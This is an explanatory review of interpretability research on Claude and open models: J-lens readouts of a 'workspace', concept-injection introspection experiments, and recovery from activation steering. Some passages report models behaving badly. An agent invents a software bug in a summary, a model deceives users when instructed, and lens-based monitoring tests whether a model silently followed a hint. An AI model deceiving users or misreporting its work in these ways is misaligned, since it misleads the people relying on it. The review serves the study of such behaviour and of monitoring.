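The lens provides one direction for every token in the vocabulary, which is more directions than the residual stream has dimensions. Researchers could therefore write almost any activation as a sum of them, and "the part that the model could put into words" would include everything. To avoid this, Gurnee and colleagues allow only short sums:

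h ≈ Σ cᵢ vᵢ

where vᵢ is the direction for token *i*, no cᵢ is negative, and at most *k* of them are above zero. They usually set *k* to 25 or less. The J-space is the set of all activations that such sums can produce. An activation's J-space component is the nearest point in that set, and the rest of the activation lies outside it. *J-Space* (2026), an independent explainer, warns against imagining a hidden room somewhere in the network. The same units carry both components.

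The lens also works poorly for anything that takes more than one token to name. "Blackmail", for example, shows up only as "black". And it lists words without showing how they relate. If the coding agent's readout contained "tests", "fail" and "delete", a researcher couldn't tell whether the agent was about to delete the old parser or had decided not to.

### Report and silent reasoning

The lens identifies words that a model is inclined to produce, so its readouts unsurprisingly match the model's reports. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude to think of a sport and then name it, "Soccer" appeared in the readout just before Claude answered "Soccer". When they replaced the "Soccer" direction with the "Rugby" direction, Claude answered "Rugby".

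A more demanding test is whether the rest of the activation could have the same effect. To get a representation of each concept without using the lens, the researchers recorded the model's activations when it was asked to talk about that concept. They split this representation into its J-space component and the remainder, then tried the swap with each part, scaled to the same size.

They did something similar for questions with an unspoken intermediate step. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the spider first. Swapping "spider" for "ant" in the J-space changed the answer from 8 to 6. The results across many such prompts were:

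| | Naming a chosen item | Two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the representation's variance in the J-space | 6–7% | 10–15% |
| Swapping the J-space component worked | 59% | 61% |
| Swapping the remainder worked | 5% | 28% |
| Swapping the remainder worked with the J-space held fixed | 0% | 6% |

In the naming task, a swap counted as successful if the new item was among the model's five most likely answers. For two-step questions, the new answer had to be the most likely one. The last row suggests that the remainder affects the output mostly indirectly, because later layers use it to rebuild the concept in the J-space.

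Another possible explanation for the spider result is that the "spider" direction contains a little of "eight", so swapping it changes the answer directly. But swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the network than swapping the answer, which suggests that the model uses the concept before working out the answer. Nanda finds this convincing for Claude. However, in a reproduction on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, the two swaps worked about equally well on some prompts, so the alternative may still explain some cases there.

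Arithmetic gives the clearest example of a sequence. As Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the top number in the readout was first 21, then 42 about eight layers later, and 49 only in the final layers.

A workspace should also make the same content available for different purposes. Swapping "France" for "China" made the model give China's capital, language and continent. Across countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps worked in only 76 of 192 trials at normal strength and 101 at double strength. At normal strength, they worked in 42 of 48 trials for countries and none of 48 for numbers. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or the lens may have the wrong directions for them.

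### Holding a concept in mind

Gurnee and colleagues told Claude to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about an old painting. Claude copied the sentence correctly while "orange" and "lemon" appeared in the J-space. When they told it to work out 3² − 2 instead, "nine" appeared, followed by "seven" in later layers.

The evidence that this is deliberate control is weaker than it appears from the examples. Mentioning a concept in the prompt put it in the J-space nearly as often as telling the model to concentrate on it, and telling the model not to think about it made little difference. The best evidence for control is that the concept appeared much less often when the prompt described it as irrelevant to the task.

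In another experiment, asking the model to imagine that some JavaScript code was Python put "python" in the J-space but barely changed a separate measure of the programming language, taken outside the J-space. The model represented the idea of Python without processing the code as if it were Python.

### What the model can do without the J-space

If the J-space works like a workspace, routine processing shouldn't need it. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude passages in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. Claude then answered "French" when asked to name the language, and gave Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author who wrote in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to, and still detected an inserted French sentence.

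The results were nearly the same across eight passages. "Spanish" appeared in the readouts about as often in every task, including the ones where swapping it made no difference. So finding a word in the J-space does not show that the model is using it for the task.

Some information enters the J-space only when the model is asked about it. A model continuing text with fixed-width lines has to track line length to break them correctly. While Claude did this, no numbers appeared in the J-space, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties didn't move the line break. When Claude was asked for the length of a line, the same swap changed its answer from "46" to "65". When it was asked for the first letter of the number, the swap changed its answer from "F" to "S".

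They also removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at every position across a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to produce. With the widest range, accuracy on two-step questions fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. Performance was almost unchanged on multiple-choice questions, judging sentiment and finding answers in a passage. The model's summaries, translations and sonnets became worse than those of Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model with its J-space intact. Performance on maths problems fell less when the model could write out its working, presumably because the text then held the intermediate results.

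Gurnee and colleagues call the unaffected tasks "automatic", but they can't reliably predict which tasks will be automatic. They suggest defining an automatic task as one that doesn't need the J-space, which would make it true by definition that automatic tasks can do without it. The Spanish and line-length experiments are better evidence, because the model used the same information each time and only the task changed.

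Removing J-space contents also made Claude's descriptions of its own processing flatter and more mechanical, though still fluent. The same happened when it described how a person felt on opening an unexpected letter. The J-space therefore seems to help the model write about experience in general, and the result is not evidence that Claude was observing experiences of its own.

### How much the J-space holds

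Gurnee and colleagues estimated that about 25 J-lens directions are active at once, which is the median for the workspace layers. They rebuilt activations from these directions, adding more until the next one helped less than a random direction would. With that many directions, the J-space explained less than 10 per cent of the variance in the activations, after subtracting what the same number of random directions would explain. *J-Space* points out that this does not mean the J-space occupies a tenth of the network or contains a tenth of the information.

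Dehaene and Naccache (2026), two of the neuroscientists behind global workspace theory, suspect that many of the 25 directions describe the same thing. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, they point out that human working memory typically holds three or four items.

Experiments added after they drafted this objection support it. Claude read lists of 80 words while Gurnee and colleagues checked which words appeared among the top 25 in the readout. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those already read were present at any point across all the workspace layers combined, with one or two in a single layer.

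When the words all belonged to one category, nearly all 80 appeared after Claude had read only the first few, including words it had not yet read. Claude was probably representing the category through its members rather than remembering the list. When a single colour followed eight animals, most of the animals disappeared.

This fits the displacement that global workspace theory predicts, but the list experiment did not test whether the displaced words became unavailable for report and reasoning. They may be out of use only briefly, since attention can retrieve them from the text.

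The effect of holding a concept depends on what else the model has to do. When Claude had to think about citrus fruits and farm animals while copying a sentence, the two concepts shared tokens 46 per cent of the time, about as often as chance would predict (53 per cent). When it had to think about citrus fruits and work out 3² − 2, the fruits and the calculation shared tokens only 9 per cent of the time, against 29 per cent expected by chance. The answer to the calculation appeared prominently in 72 per cent of these responses, down from 95 per cent when the calculation was the only extra task. Claude never had to write the answer down, so these figures don't measure how often it would have got the calculation wrong.

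### Comparison with the brain

Dehaene and Naccache objected that the first draft of the research hadn't shown ignition in Claude, meaning the sudden entry of a signal into the workspace. Gurnee and colleagues then blended the representations of two countries in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In early layers, the activation changed gradually with the blend. From about layer 38, it stayed close to one country, then switched sharply to the other as the blend changed. Even when the blend was most ambiguous, the model usually settled on one country.

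The result makes the analogy more plausible, but activations outside the J-space also settled on one country, though somewhat later and less sharply. The experiment tested how the model chooses between two strong signals, whereas Dehaene and Naccache had proposed strengthening a single faint one, for example by raising the contrast of an image, and checking whether the signal enters the J-space suddenly. They still don't consider ignition fully demonstrated.

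Gurnee and colleagues tested Claude's self-control by giving it a sentence that implied a country without naming it, such as one about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. They then asked it to name either that country or a different one. Removing the representation of "France" from the early workspace layers hardly affected Claude's ability to name France when asked to, but made it about five times as likely to name France when asked for a different country. Removing it from the late layers made Claude less likely to name France in either case. Claude apparently needs the early representation to hold back an answer, much as people need to be aware of a prompted response to avoid giving it.

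Dehaene and Naccache also see large differences between Claude and a person:

- **Recurrence.** A transformer lacks the loops of activity that sustain the brain's workspace. Successive layers can do some of the work of a loop, and so can writing tokens and reading them back. But Claude has no activity of its own between inputs, so it can't show the patterns of spontaneous brain activity that sleep and anaesthesia disrupt.
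- **Sense of self.** Claude has no body in a particular place that could produce signals of pleasure or pain.
- **Lasting memory.** A conversation doesn't change Claude's weights. Dehaene and Naccache think it therefore probably has no sense of being the same self over time. A coding agent could reread notes from an earlier session, but these would reach it as text.

Despite these differences, they conclude that the J-space meets their criterion for global availability (C1) and shows preliminary signs of self-monitoring (C2). They regard the discovery as a landmark in consciousness research. Nanda agrees that the lens has revealed something significant, but thinks the finding matters whether or not the J-space resembles a global workspace. He also warns that it is easy to read too much into explanations devised after the fact.

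The disagreement has little effect on the experimental results. An engineer would expect a system that reasons in several steps to store intermediate results where many processes can use them. That would explain much of what Gurnee and colleagues found, even if the brain worked quite differently.

### Signs of self-monitoring after post-training

A language model first learns to predict text of all kinds. Post-training then teaches this base model to respond as an assistant. Gurnee and colleagues found a J-space in the base model, but it didn't seem to favour any particular point of view. After post-training, the J-space began to include the assistant's reactions. When a user mentioned taking 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol, "dangerous" and "WARNING" appeared in the post-trained model's J-space while it was still reading the message. At the same point, the base model's J-space contained words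 such as "pain" and "feels".

That reaction concerns the user. Three other experiments looked for reactions to the model's own behaviour.

In the first, Claude played characters such as a cynic or a demon. "Disclaimer" and "fictional" often ranked highly at the start of its turns, but not when it answered as Claude, and never in the base model.

In the second, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude to choose between options such as better animal welfare and cheaper food, and later prefilled the start of its answer with the option it had rejected. The word "BUT" then appeared strongly in Claude's J-space, much more than in the base model or after a prefilled factual error. Yet Claude went on to argue for the rejected option in 88 per cent of cases. When the prefill contained a factual error or misrepresented someone else's preference, Claude defended the mistake only 3 per cent of the time.

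In the third experiment, researchers told Claude not to think about a concept while copying a sentence. The concept nearly always appeared anyway. In the post-trained model, words beginning with "fail" appeared in 93 per cent of trials and "damn" in 82 per cent, compared with 17 and 30 per cent in the base model. Neither appeared when Claude was told to think about the concept.

Dehaene and Naccache suggest that "damn" may reflect something like human error monitoring. That is possible, but suppression failed in almost every trial, so there were hardly any successes to compare with the failures. The instruction alone may have produced the word. A better test would vary the instruction until the model succeeded about half the time, then check whether "damn" appeared mainly after failures.

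It is also unclear whether the model uses any of these signals to control what it does, which self-monitoring requires. "BUT" seems to mark a conflict, though Claude usually carried on as if there were none. Gurnee and colleagues don't report removing "BUT", "damn" or "disclaimer" to see whether the model's behaviour changed. For now, these words are better evidence that the model represents its own behaviour than that it controls that behaviour.

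### Counterfactual reflection training

If a model reasons with representations of things it could say, changing what it would say should change how it reasons. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by training Claude Haiku 4.5 to reflect on its work when interrupted. They stopped thousands of tasks partway through and added a question to each, such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" Another copy of the model wrote the answers using principles from Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave. They trained the model only on these answers, without showing it the principles or training it to complete the tasks.

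They then tested the model without asking it to reflect. In one test, it had to summarise work in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and had invented one. In the other, it played a professional whose instructions included deceiving the user. A score of 0 meant full honesty and 1 meant outright deception. After training, words such as "ethical" and "honestly" became more common in the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues also removed the directions for such words from both versions of the model:

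| | Before training | After training | Before training, words removed | After training, words removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented bug | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Deceptive instructions | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.23 |

Removing the words cancelled about five-sixths of the improvement on the first test and had no effect on the untrained model. This is good evidence that the training worked largely through those representations. The second result is less clear because removing the words also made the untrained model more deceptive, and the trained model still scored 0.25 lower.

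Nanda considers the training technique "very cool" but weak evidence for the theory behind the lens, because many theories of how language models work could have suggested it. That criticism is fair when applied to the improvement in honesty, but the effect of removing the words is stronger evidence, because the theory predicted where in the model the improvement would come from.

### Replications and criticism

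Researchers outside Anthropic have reproduced parts of the work on open models. *J-Space* applied both lenses to Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, using a prompt about the animal that spins webs. The J-lens ranked "Spiders" first in layers 22 to 24 of 34, while "spider" didn't appear in the logit lens's top words until after layer 26. Neuronpedia's *Jacobian Lens* shows the same example on a Qwen model. *JLence* rebuilt the method from its description and ran it on four models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. Its Jacobians agreed with a separate numerical check to within about 1 or 2 per cent, which confirms the calculation but doesn't show that these models have a workspace.

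At least one attempt at replication failed. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* tried the lens on GPT-2, a much smaller and older model. The failure could mean that the method is less general than it seems, or that GPT-2 has no comparable structure. Gurnee and colleagues studied mainly large models and don't know how the J-space changes with size. Applying the lens to a series of models that differ only in size would help separate the two explanations.

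A reader's comment on Nanda's review reports a test, using Qwen2.5-7B, of whether the lens could detect when a model had silently followed a hint. The lens scored 0.746, while a simple method based on the words in the transcript scored 0.690. The difference was smaller than the margin the reader had set in advance for success, so the test did not establish that looking inside the model was better than reading what it wrote.

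## Experiments that alter a language model's internal state

When a word such as "fail" appears in Claude's J-space, it is unclear what the word refers to and whether Claude could report it. Reports are easier to check in steering experiments, because researchers can compare them with the pattern they added to the model's internal state. They can also run the same prompt with nothing added. If the model reports an injected concept only when there is one, it can't have worked it out from the prompt, which is identical both times.

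The runs without an injection matter as much as the runs with one, because a model that always answered "yes, I detect something" would catch every injection. Psychologists combine hits and false alarms in a measure called d′ ("d prime"):

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the share of injection trials on which the model reports an injection, F is the share of control trials on which it does so, and z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A model that says yes equally often in both cases scores 0, however often that is. Hits of 99.5 per cent with false alarms of 0.5 per cent give about 5.15, the score that *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) reports for a model with special training in detecting steering. Models without such training do much worse.

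### Concept injection

Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, introduced the method known as concept injection in October 2025. For the word "bread", it works like this:

1. Ask the model to talk about bread, and record its activations on the last token before its reply. Subtract the average of the activations for other words, which leaves a vector for whatever is specific to bread.
2. In a new conversation, tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its "mind" on some trials. Ask whether it detects one and, if so, what the thought is about.
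3. Add the vector to the residual stream at one layer, starting just before the question and continuing until the reply ends.
4. Have another model judge the reply. It counts as a success if it is coherent, reports an injected thought, names the right concept, and reports the thought before mentioning the concept.

Lindsey did this with 50 randomly chosen words. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20 per cent of trials at the best strength and the best layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the network. The released Claude models gave no false positives in 100 control trials. Their true rate may still be above zero, since a model with a false-positive rate of 3 per cent would give none in 100 trials about one time in twenty. The 20 per cent figure may be slightly too high, because Lindsey chose the layer and strength after seeing which worked best.

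The scoring reflects Lindsey's four criteria for an introspective report. The report must be accurate, and it must be grounded, which the control trials test. The state must influence the report internally rather than through text the model has already written. Finally, the model must register the state before or while it produces the report, a requirement Lindsey calls metacognitive representation.

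One of Claude's replies shows why the criterion of internality is needed. After "amphitheaters" was injected into a late layer, Claude denied detecting anything, used the word mid-sentence while describing its mental state, and only then reported an injected thought. Claude could have picked up the clue from its own text, as any reader could have.

Metacognitive representation is harder to test. An impulse to say "bread" doesn't directly answer Lindsey's question of whether there is an injected thought, but it might lead the model to say yes if that were the easiest way to start talking about bread. Lindsey therefore tried a version in which the model could talk about any concept if it detected nothing. Opus 4.1 still detected the injection on 18 per cent of 50 trials. Injecting the vectors also didn't make Claude say yes more often to unrelated questions whose answer was no.

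The ability is unreliable even in the best model Lindsey tested. Claude usually didn't report weak injections, and strong ones took over its reply or made it incoherent. Sometimes Claude denied detecting a concept that still affected its wording, as when an injection of "ocean" produced "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Claude did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". Random vectors had to be much larger than concept vectors to have any effect, and even then Claude reported only 9 out of 100.

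The model was much better at noticing injected concepts when the experiment was explained to it. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1, without that explanation, whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injecting a concept raised the share of affirmative answers from 20 to 42 per cent, but only 2 of 50 replies suggested any awareness of the concept itself.

### How an injection changes the answer

Anthropic doesn't release Claude's weights, so outside researchers can't repeat these experiments on it, and most later work uses open models. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Macar, Yang and colleagues, including Lindsey, looked for the parts of Gemma 3 27B that produce the report of an injected concept. The model detected about 39 per cent of injections across 500 concepts, with no false positives.

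Macar and colleagues tested the MLP in each layer, the part that processes each position separately. They replaced the output of each MLP in turn with its average output from runs without an injection. Doing this in layer 45 of 62 cut the detection rate from 39.0 to 24.2 per cent, the largest drop for any layer. Replacing whole attention layers had little effect.

Macar and colleagues examined the MLPs using transcoders, separately trained networks that approximate an MLP with a large number of simpler features. Some of these features, which they call gates, push the model towards answering "no". The gates are most active when there is no injection, so the model says "no" by default. Other features in earlier layers, called evidence carriers, become more active as an injection gets stronger and reduce the gates' activity, which weakens the push towards "no". There are hundreds of thousands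 of evidence carriers, each responding to changes in a particular direction. Some respond to specific subjects, such as geological terms when the injected concept is granite, while others seem to respond to interjections and changes of tone.

If this is right, holding the gates at their normal level should stop the model from reporting injections. When Macar and colleagues set the 200 or so top-ranked gates to the values they have without an injection, detection fell from 39.5 to 10.1 per cent. Giving the gates their injected values when there was no injection made the model report one up to 25.1 per cent of the time. When the researchers supplied the start of a positive answer and the model had to name the concept, holding the gates at their normal level reduced accuracy less, from 57.7 to 46.2 per cent. Detecting an injection and naming the concept therefore seem to depend on largely different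 parts of the model.

Macar and colleagues tested whether models report injected concepts simply because some concept vectors point in a direction that means "yes". They subtracted one concept's vector from another's and injected the difference, then injected its exact opposite. If a single direction were responsible, at most one of the two injections could trigger a report. For pairs of easily detected concepts, both did so in 23.3 per cent of cases. A single direction explains some of the variation between concepts, but not all of it.

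Training determines whether a model defaults to "no". Before post-training, Gemma reported injections on about 40 per cent of trials with an injection and 42 per cent of trials without one, which gives a d′ of about zero. The researchers also tested checkpoints of another model, OLMo, from successive stages of training. After training on example answers, OLMo still gave many false positives. It first distinguished the two kinds of trial after direct preference optimisation, in which a model learns from pairs of answers to favour the better one. The improvement disappeared when the researchers shuffled which answer counted as better. The pairs didn't have to cover any particular subject, so the model didn't need examples of introspection. It is still unclear why comparing answers has this effect.

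Post-training also seems to suppress some correct reports. Gemma, like many chatbots, has a direction in its activations associated with refusing requests. Removing it raised detection from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent at a weaker injection strength, and false positives from 0 to 7.3 per cent. If half of all trials included an injection, about 90 per cent of the altered model's positive reports would still be right, so the gain did not come just from answering yes more often. Adding one trained vector to the model raised detection even more, by 74.7 percentage points on concepts not used in training, with no false positives.

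### Reporting where the injection happened

In these experiments, models answered in free-form text that another model had to judge. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, avoided this by asking where the change was. Each prompt contained ten labelled words. The researchers injected a concept at one of the words or at none, and the model had to give that word's label or answer "none". They scored only the model's preferred first token, so it had no earlier text of its own to draw on. As *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) points out, asking for a location also makes it harder for a model to succeed through some general difference between altered and unaltered runs.

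Zou and colleagues found two sets of attention heads that mattered in each of three models. A set of 32 "gate heads" in the middle layers affected whether the model reported a position. One or two "router heads" in a later layer affected which position it reported. In one experiment, they started from a run without an injection, gave the gate heads their outputs from an injection at one word, and gave the router heads their outputs from an injection at another. These are the results, averaged over six ways of labelling the words:

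| | Qwen3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct position when there was an injection | 54.5% | 44.3% | 66.0% |
| Correctly answered "none" | 89.4% | 62.8% | 87.8% |
| Mixed outputs: answer matched the router heads | 38.0% | 37.8% | 40.1% |
| Mixed outputs: answer matched the gate heads | 2.9% | 3.2% | 4.9% |

Resetting the gate heads in an injected run made all three models answer "none" more often, and supplying router-head outputs from an injected run did not fully reverse this. So a model can have information about where a change occurred without reporting the change.

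The accuracy figures somewhat overstate the models' ability, because Zou and colleagues kept only the 300 concepts that worked best in preliminary trials. The results also depended heavily on the labels. When these were the digits 0 to 9 in shuffled order, Llama correctly answered "none" only 13 per cent of the time. But the size of the disturbance alone can't explain the successes, since accuracy was below chance with random vectors of the same size.

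Attention heads were important here but hardly mattered in Macar and colleagues' study, probably because the tasks differed. Zou and colleagues changed one earlier word, and attention has to carry any trace of that change to the point where the answer begins. In the original procedure, the injection is already present at that point, so an MLP can respond to it directly. Both studies found that one mechanism controls whether the model reports a change and another supplies the details. However, the mechanism that controls reporting may be different in each study, rather than part of one general system for monitoring internal states.

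### Signals that don't reach the answer

A model can also have more information about an injection than its answer shows. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, studied this in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. Transformers store some results of their computations for each token, known as keys and values, and reuse them when processing later tokens. The researchers injected a concept only while the model processed the first part of a conversation. When they later asked about the injection, the only traces of it were in the stored keys and values, because the text of the first part was fixed in advance and contained no clues.

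At first the model seemed to detect nothing. It answered "yes" with a probability of 0.2 per cent without an injection and 0.3 per cent with one. The researchers then added a document to the prompt that explained how a transformer could access its earlier states and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper. The probabilities rose to 0.8 and 39.9 per cent, raising d′ from about 0.1 to 2.2. If the document had only made the model more willing to say yes, both probabilities would have gone up and d′ would have stayed about the same.

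Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used the logit lens, an older method of reading words from a layer's activations, to trace the information through the model's layers. The signal for "yes" appeared around layer 48 of 64, some way after the layers they had altered. It peaked between layers 58 and 62, where the reading approached 100 per cent after an injection, then dropped sharply in the last two or three layers. Gates like those Macar and colleagues found in Gemma might explain this drop in Qwen, but nobody has tested this.

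The wording of the question had large effects that are hard to explain. Asking vaguely whether some concept seemed "particularly salient" gave 68 to 84 per cent accuracy, where guessing would give 50. Describing the method accurately gave only 42 to 70 per cent. The best result came from combining the vague question with meaningless filler text. The vague question is also easier, because a model could answer it from the concept itself without detecting the interference. The document that helped Qwen-32B so much lowered Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 75.2 to 37.9 per cent.

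Injections also raised the probability of "yes" on some questions unrelated to introspection. The increase was as large as 25.8 percentage points on questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, compared with up to 39.1 points on the introspection question. Answers to plain factual questions barely changed. Part of the increase on the introspection question may therefore come from the injection making the model less certain.

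In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), researchers gave a model an internal state associated with pain. This changed the model's behaviour, and the researchers could still decode the state at the point where the answer formed. After training, the model could name the state without error. Without that training, no way of asking produced more reports of it than matched controls did, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points. The result shows that a state can influence what a model does, and be available to whatever produces its answers, without the model reporting it. It does not show whether the model felt anything.

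### Detection without knowledge of the content

Lindsey's success rate counts only trials in which the model named the right concept, which suggests that the model both detected the injected thought and identified its content. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, argue that models detect only that something is unusual. On their account, the model finds the right word later, because the injection still makes it more likely to mention that concept.

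Researchers repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two very large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer, Qwen reported 53.9 per cent of injections, but it named the concept correctly on at most 13.9 per cent of trials at any layer. Of its 4,733 wrong guesses, 75 per cent were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21 per cent. Both models tended to fall back on common, concrete and pleasant words. If they had partial access to the injected concept, one would expect related guesses instead, such as "music" for "trumpets".

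Three further experiments separated detecting an injection from naming the injected concept. In the first, Lederman and Mahowald replaced the model's initial "Ok" with the concept word, such as "Bread". This increased correct naming more than detection at every layer. In the second, they stopped the injection before Qwen began its reply. Detection hardly changed, but the model mentioned the right concept much less often after injections in the middle and later layers. In the third, wrong guesses came earlier than correct ones, at about 12 words into Qwen's reply compared with about 15 to 43, depending on the layer. These results fit a model that registers a disturbance, makes a guess, and is sometimes pushed towards the right word as it writes.

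Their control questions gave weaker support for detection itself. At many layers, an injection made Qwen as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself. Even at a layer and strength where this problem was small, Qwen said on 29 per cent of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and agreed on 16 per cent that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported its own injections more often than it made any of these other claims, so some of the effect remains, but it is smaller than the raw detection rate suggests. The absence of false positives on ordinary control trials doesn't rule out this problem, because those trials contain no injection to cause it.

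This criticism is consistent with Lindsey's claim that Claude detects some injections. It is also consistent with the mechanism in Gemma, where many different evidence carriers act on the same gates, much as one would expect in a detector that ignores content. Nor does it affect Zou and colleagues' results, since their models only had to say where the change was. But it undermines the assumption that a model must have read the content of its own state if it names the injected concept correctly. Lindsey requires the model to report an injection before naming the concept, but this doesn't rescue the assumption, because Lederman and Mahowald also expect the report to come first.

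The best opposing evidence comes from Qwen-32B. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues injected one of nine concepts, stopped the injection, and then asked the model to choose the concept's number from a shuffled list. With the best prompt, readings from the model's late layers identified "programming" almost every time and "death" and "truth" more than 85 per cent of the time, but never "cats" or "bread". Overall, the readings gave 1.66 of a possible 3.17 bits of information about which concept was injected. A tendency to say "death" wouldn't by itself lead the model to pick the right number. But as Pearson-Vogel and colleagues acknowledge, the injected representation might have persisted and made the matching item stand out, without the model recognising it as an injection. Identification was also best with a prompt under which the model detected injections no better than chance, which supports Lederman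 and Mahowald's view that detection and identification can occur separately.

### An altered state or an odd prompt

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel accept in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that the model's reports depend on its internal state, but they question what the model is detecting. In Lindsey's experiment, "someone altered my activations" and "something here is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials, so a model that could detect only that something was unusual would score the same as one that could detect the alteration itself.

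They therefore added trials in which the prompt was strange but the activations were left alone. These began with a string of sentences telling the model that it was obsessed with a certain concept, couldn't stop thinking about it and had to bring it up in every reply. The model then had to say whether it had received an injected thought:

| Share of trials with a reported injection | Nothing unusual | Injection | Odd prompt |
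|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.0% | 10.9% | 48.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.6% | 35.8% | 32.9% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.8% |

Gemma reported an injection more than four times as often after an odd prompt as after a real injection. It may not have been mistaken about its own states, though, because it had no way to report the prompt as the cause, and reading an insistent claim about being unable to stop thinking about sushi could reasonably count as having a thought put into its "mind".

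Singh and colleagues' second test deals with this by adding "prompt manipulation" as a possible answer. With one version of the instructions, Llama 3.1 70B classified real injections as injections 40 per cent of the time and as prompt manipulation 38 per cent of the time. But it classified only 17 per cent of odd prompts as injections, so its answers did carry some information about the difference. It also said that nothing had happened on 55 per cent of the trials with an odd prompt, although the manipulation was visible in the text. A model that misses this may do badly at the task for reasons unrelated to introspection.

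The injections in Singh and colleagues' main experiments with Llama 70B were also unusually early, at layer 2 of 80, because the team used whichever layer each model detected best. A change this close to the input may be much harder to distinguish from a strange word than one made two-thirds of the way through the model, where Claude did best. Repeating the three-way test with injections in the middle layers would show whether the confusion persists.

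Other experiments give mixed evidence on this point. When Lederman and Mahowald made "Bread" appear for no reason in a model's own turn, neither model reported an injected thought unless there was one. Lindsey found that Claude could copy a sentence correctly while naming a concept injected over the same words, so it didn't simply mistake the concept for part of the text. But Qwen-32B did about as well when Pearson-Vogel and colleagues told it, falsely, that they had fine-tuned its weights. It seems to have detected a change without being able to tell what kind it was.

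Asking a model about both what it sees and any injected concept in the same test would better show whether it can tell them apart. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) does this with models that take images as well as text. The model has to state what it sees, whether it detects an injected concept, and what that concept is. A model that mistook an injected airplane for part of the picture would list the airplane among the things it sees instead of reporting it as the injected concept.

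Even a model that passed such a test might not satisfy Singh and colleagues, who require a representation *about* the altered state. They imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations get too large. The report would be accurate and depend on the internal state, but there would be little reason to call it introspection. Zou and colleagues' random vectors count against that rule, at least in their task. Zou and colleagues also reject the broader argument, and hold that detecting an internally caused anomaly is a form of introspective access as long as the report isn't a direct translation of the change into words.

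The mechanism in Gemma fits either description, and Macar and colleagues themselves call it anomaly detection. It is real and depends on the model's internal state, so to that extent their finding and Lindsey's withstand the criticism. There is much less evidence that the model recognises the anomaly as interference with its own activations. That distinction would matter in the earlier example of the coding agent, because the user can find and delete a sentence planted in the log, but a change to the agent's activations would not appear there.

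### Recovery from steering

In all these experiments, the researchers asked the model about its state but did not test whether it would act on that information. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) studied whether models return to a task on their own when steering diverts them from it.

Researchers gave five models 38 requests for explanations, such as how to organise a closet. While each model answered, they boosted a feature for an unrelated topic, such as cooking terms, on every token. They set the strength so that first attempts scored about 30 out of 100 for relevance. Another model then looked for explicit restarts, such as "wait, that's not right", and scored the parts of the answer before and after each one.

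In one example, researchers asked Llama 3.3 70B to explain how to calculate a probability while they boosted a feature for body positions. The model began by describing standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote that it had made a mistake and started again. The new explanation scored 75, up from 0, although it included a stray reference to a law of optics.

Llama 3.3 70B restarted in 7.4 per cent of its answers, and in 3.8 per cent it restarted and improved. The other four models, Llama 3.1 8B and three Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, each did so in less than 1 per cent. None of the 7,892 answers without steering contained a restart. The largest model did best, but it also differed from the others in training and design, so size may not be the reason. The measure misses cases where a model returns to the subject without saying so.

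A model might restart because it detects the steering or because it has just read its own irrelevant text. To find out, McKenzie and colleagues took the beginnings of steered answers and gave them to the same model, without steering, as if it had written them. The unsteered model restarted in 7.0 to 13.5 per cent of cases, compared with 2 to 3 per cent for the steered model in a matched comparison. The irrelevant text is therefore enough to cause a restart, and steering makes one less likely. Steering also reduced the share of restarts that improved the answer, from about 95 per cent to about 50 per cent.

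What happens after the restart is harder to explain, because the steering continues. Once the model has written a few relevant sentences, it may stay on the subject simply by continuing them. McKenzie and colleagues tested this on 447 answers in which the model had recovered, and scored the relevance of the text under continued steering:

| Text before the scored passage | Average score |
|---|---|
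| None | 8.7 |
| Relevant text of the same length, written without steering | 30.4 |
| The model's own answer, including its correction | 54.5 |

The last row gives the score of the model's own text after the correction. Having relevant text to continue accounts for roughly half of the improvement. The rest could come from something inside the model that counteracts the steering, or from the wording of the correction. A sentence such as "I made a mistake, the question was about probability" probably keeps the answer on topic better than an ordinary sentence about probability.

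There is some evidence that internal features contribute to recovery. McKenzie and colleagues identified 26 features that responded differently to relevant and irrelevant answers, and switched them off. Successful recoveries fell from 3.8 to 2.8 per cent, while first attempts were about as good as before. Switching off random features with similar activity didn't reduce recoveries. But only about half of the 26 features were more active during irrelevant text, while the rest were more active during relevant text, and the researchers don't claim to have found a monitoring circuit.

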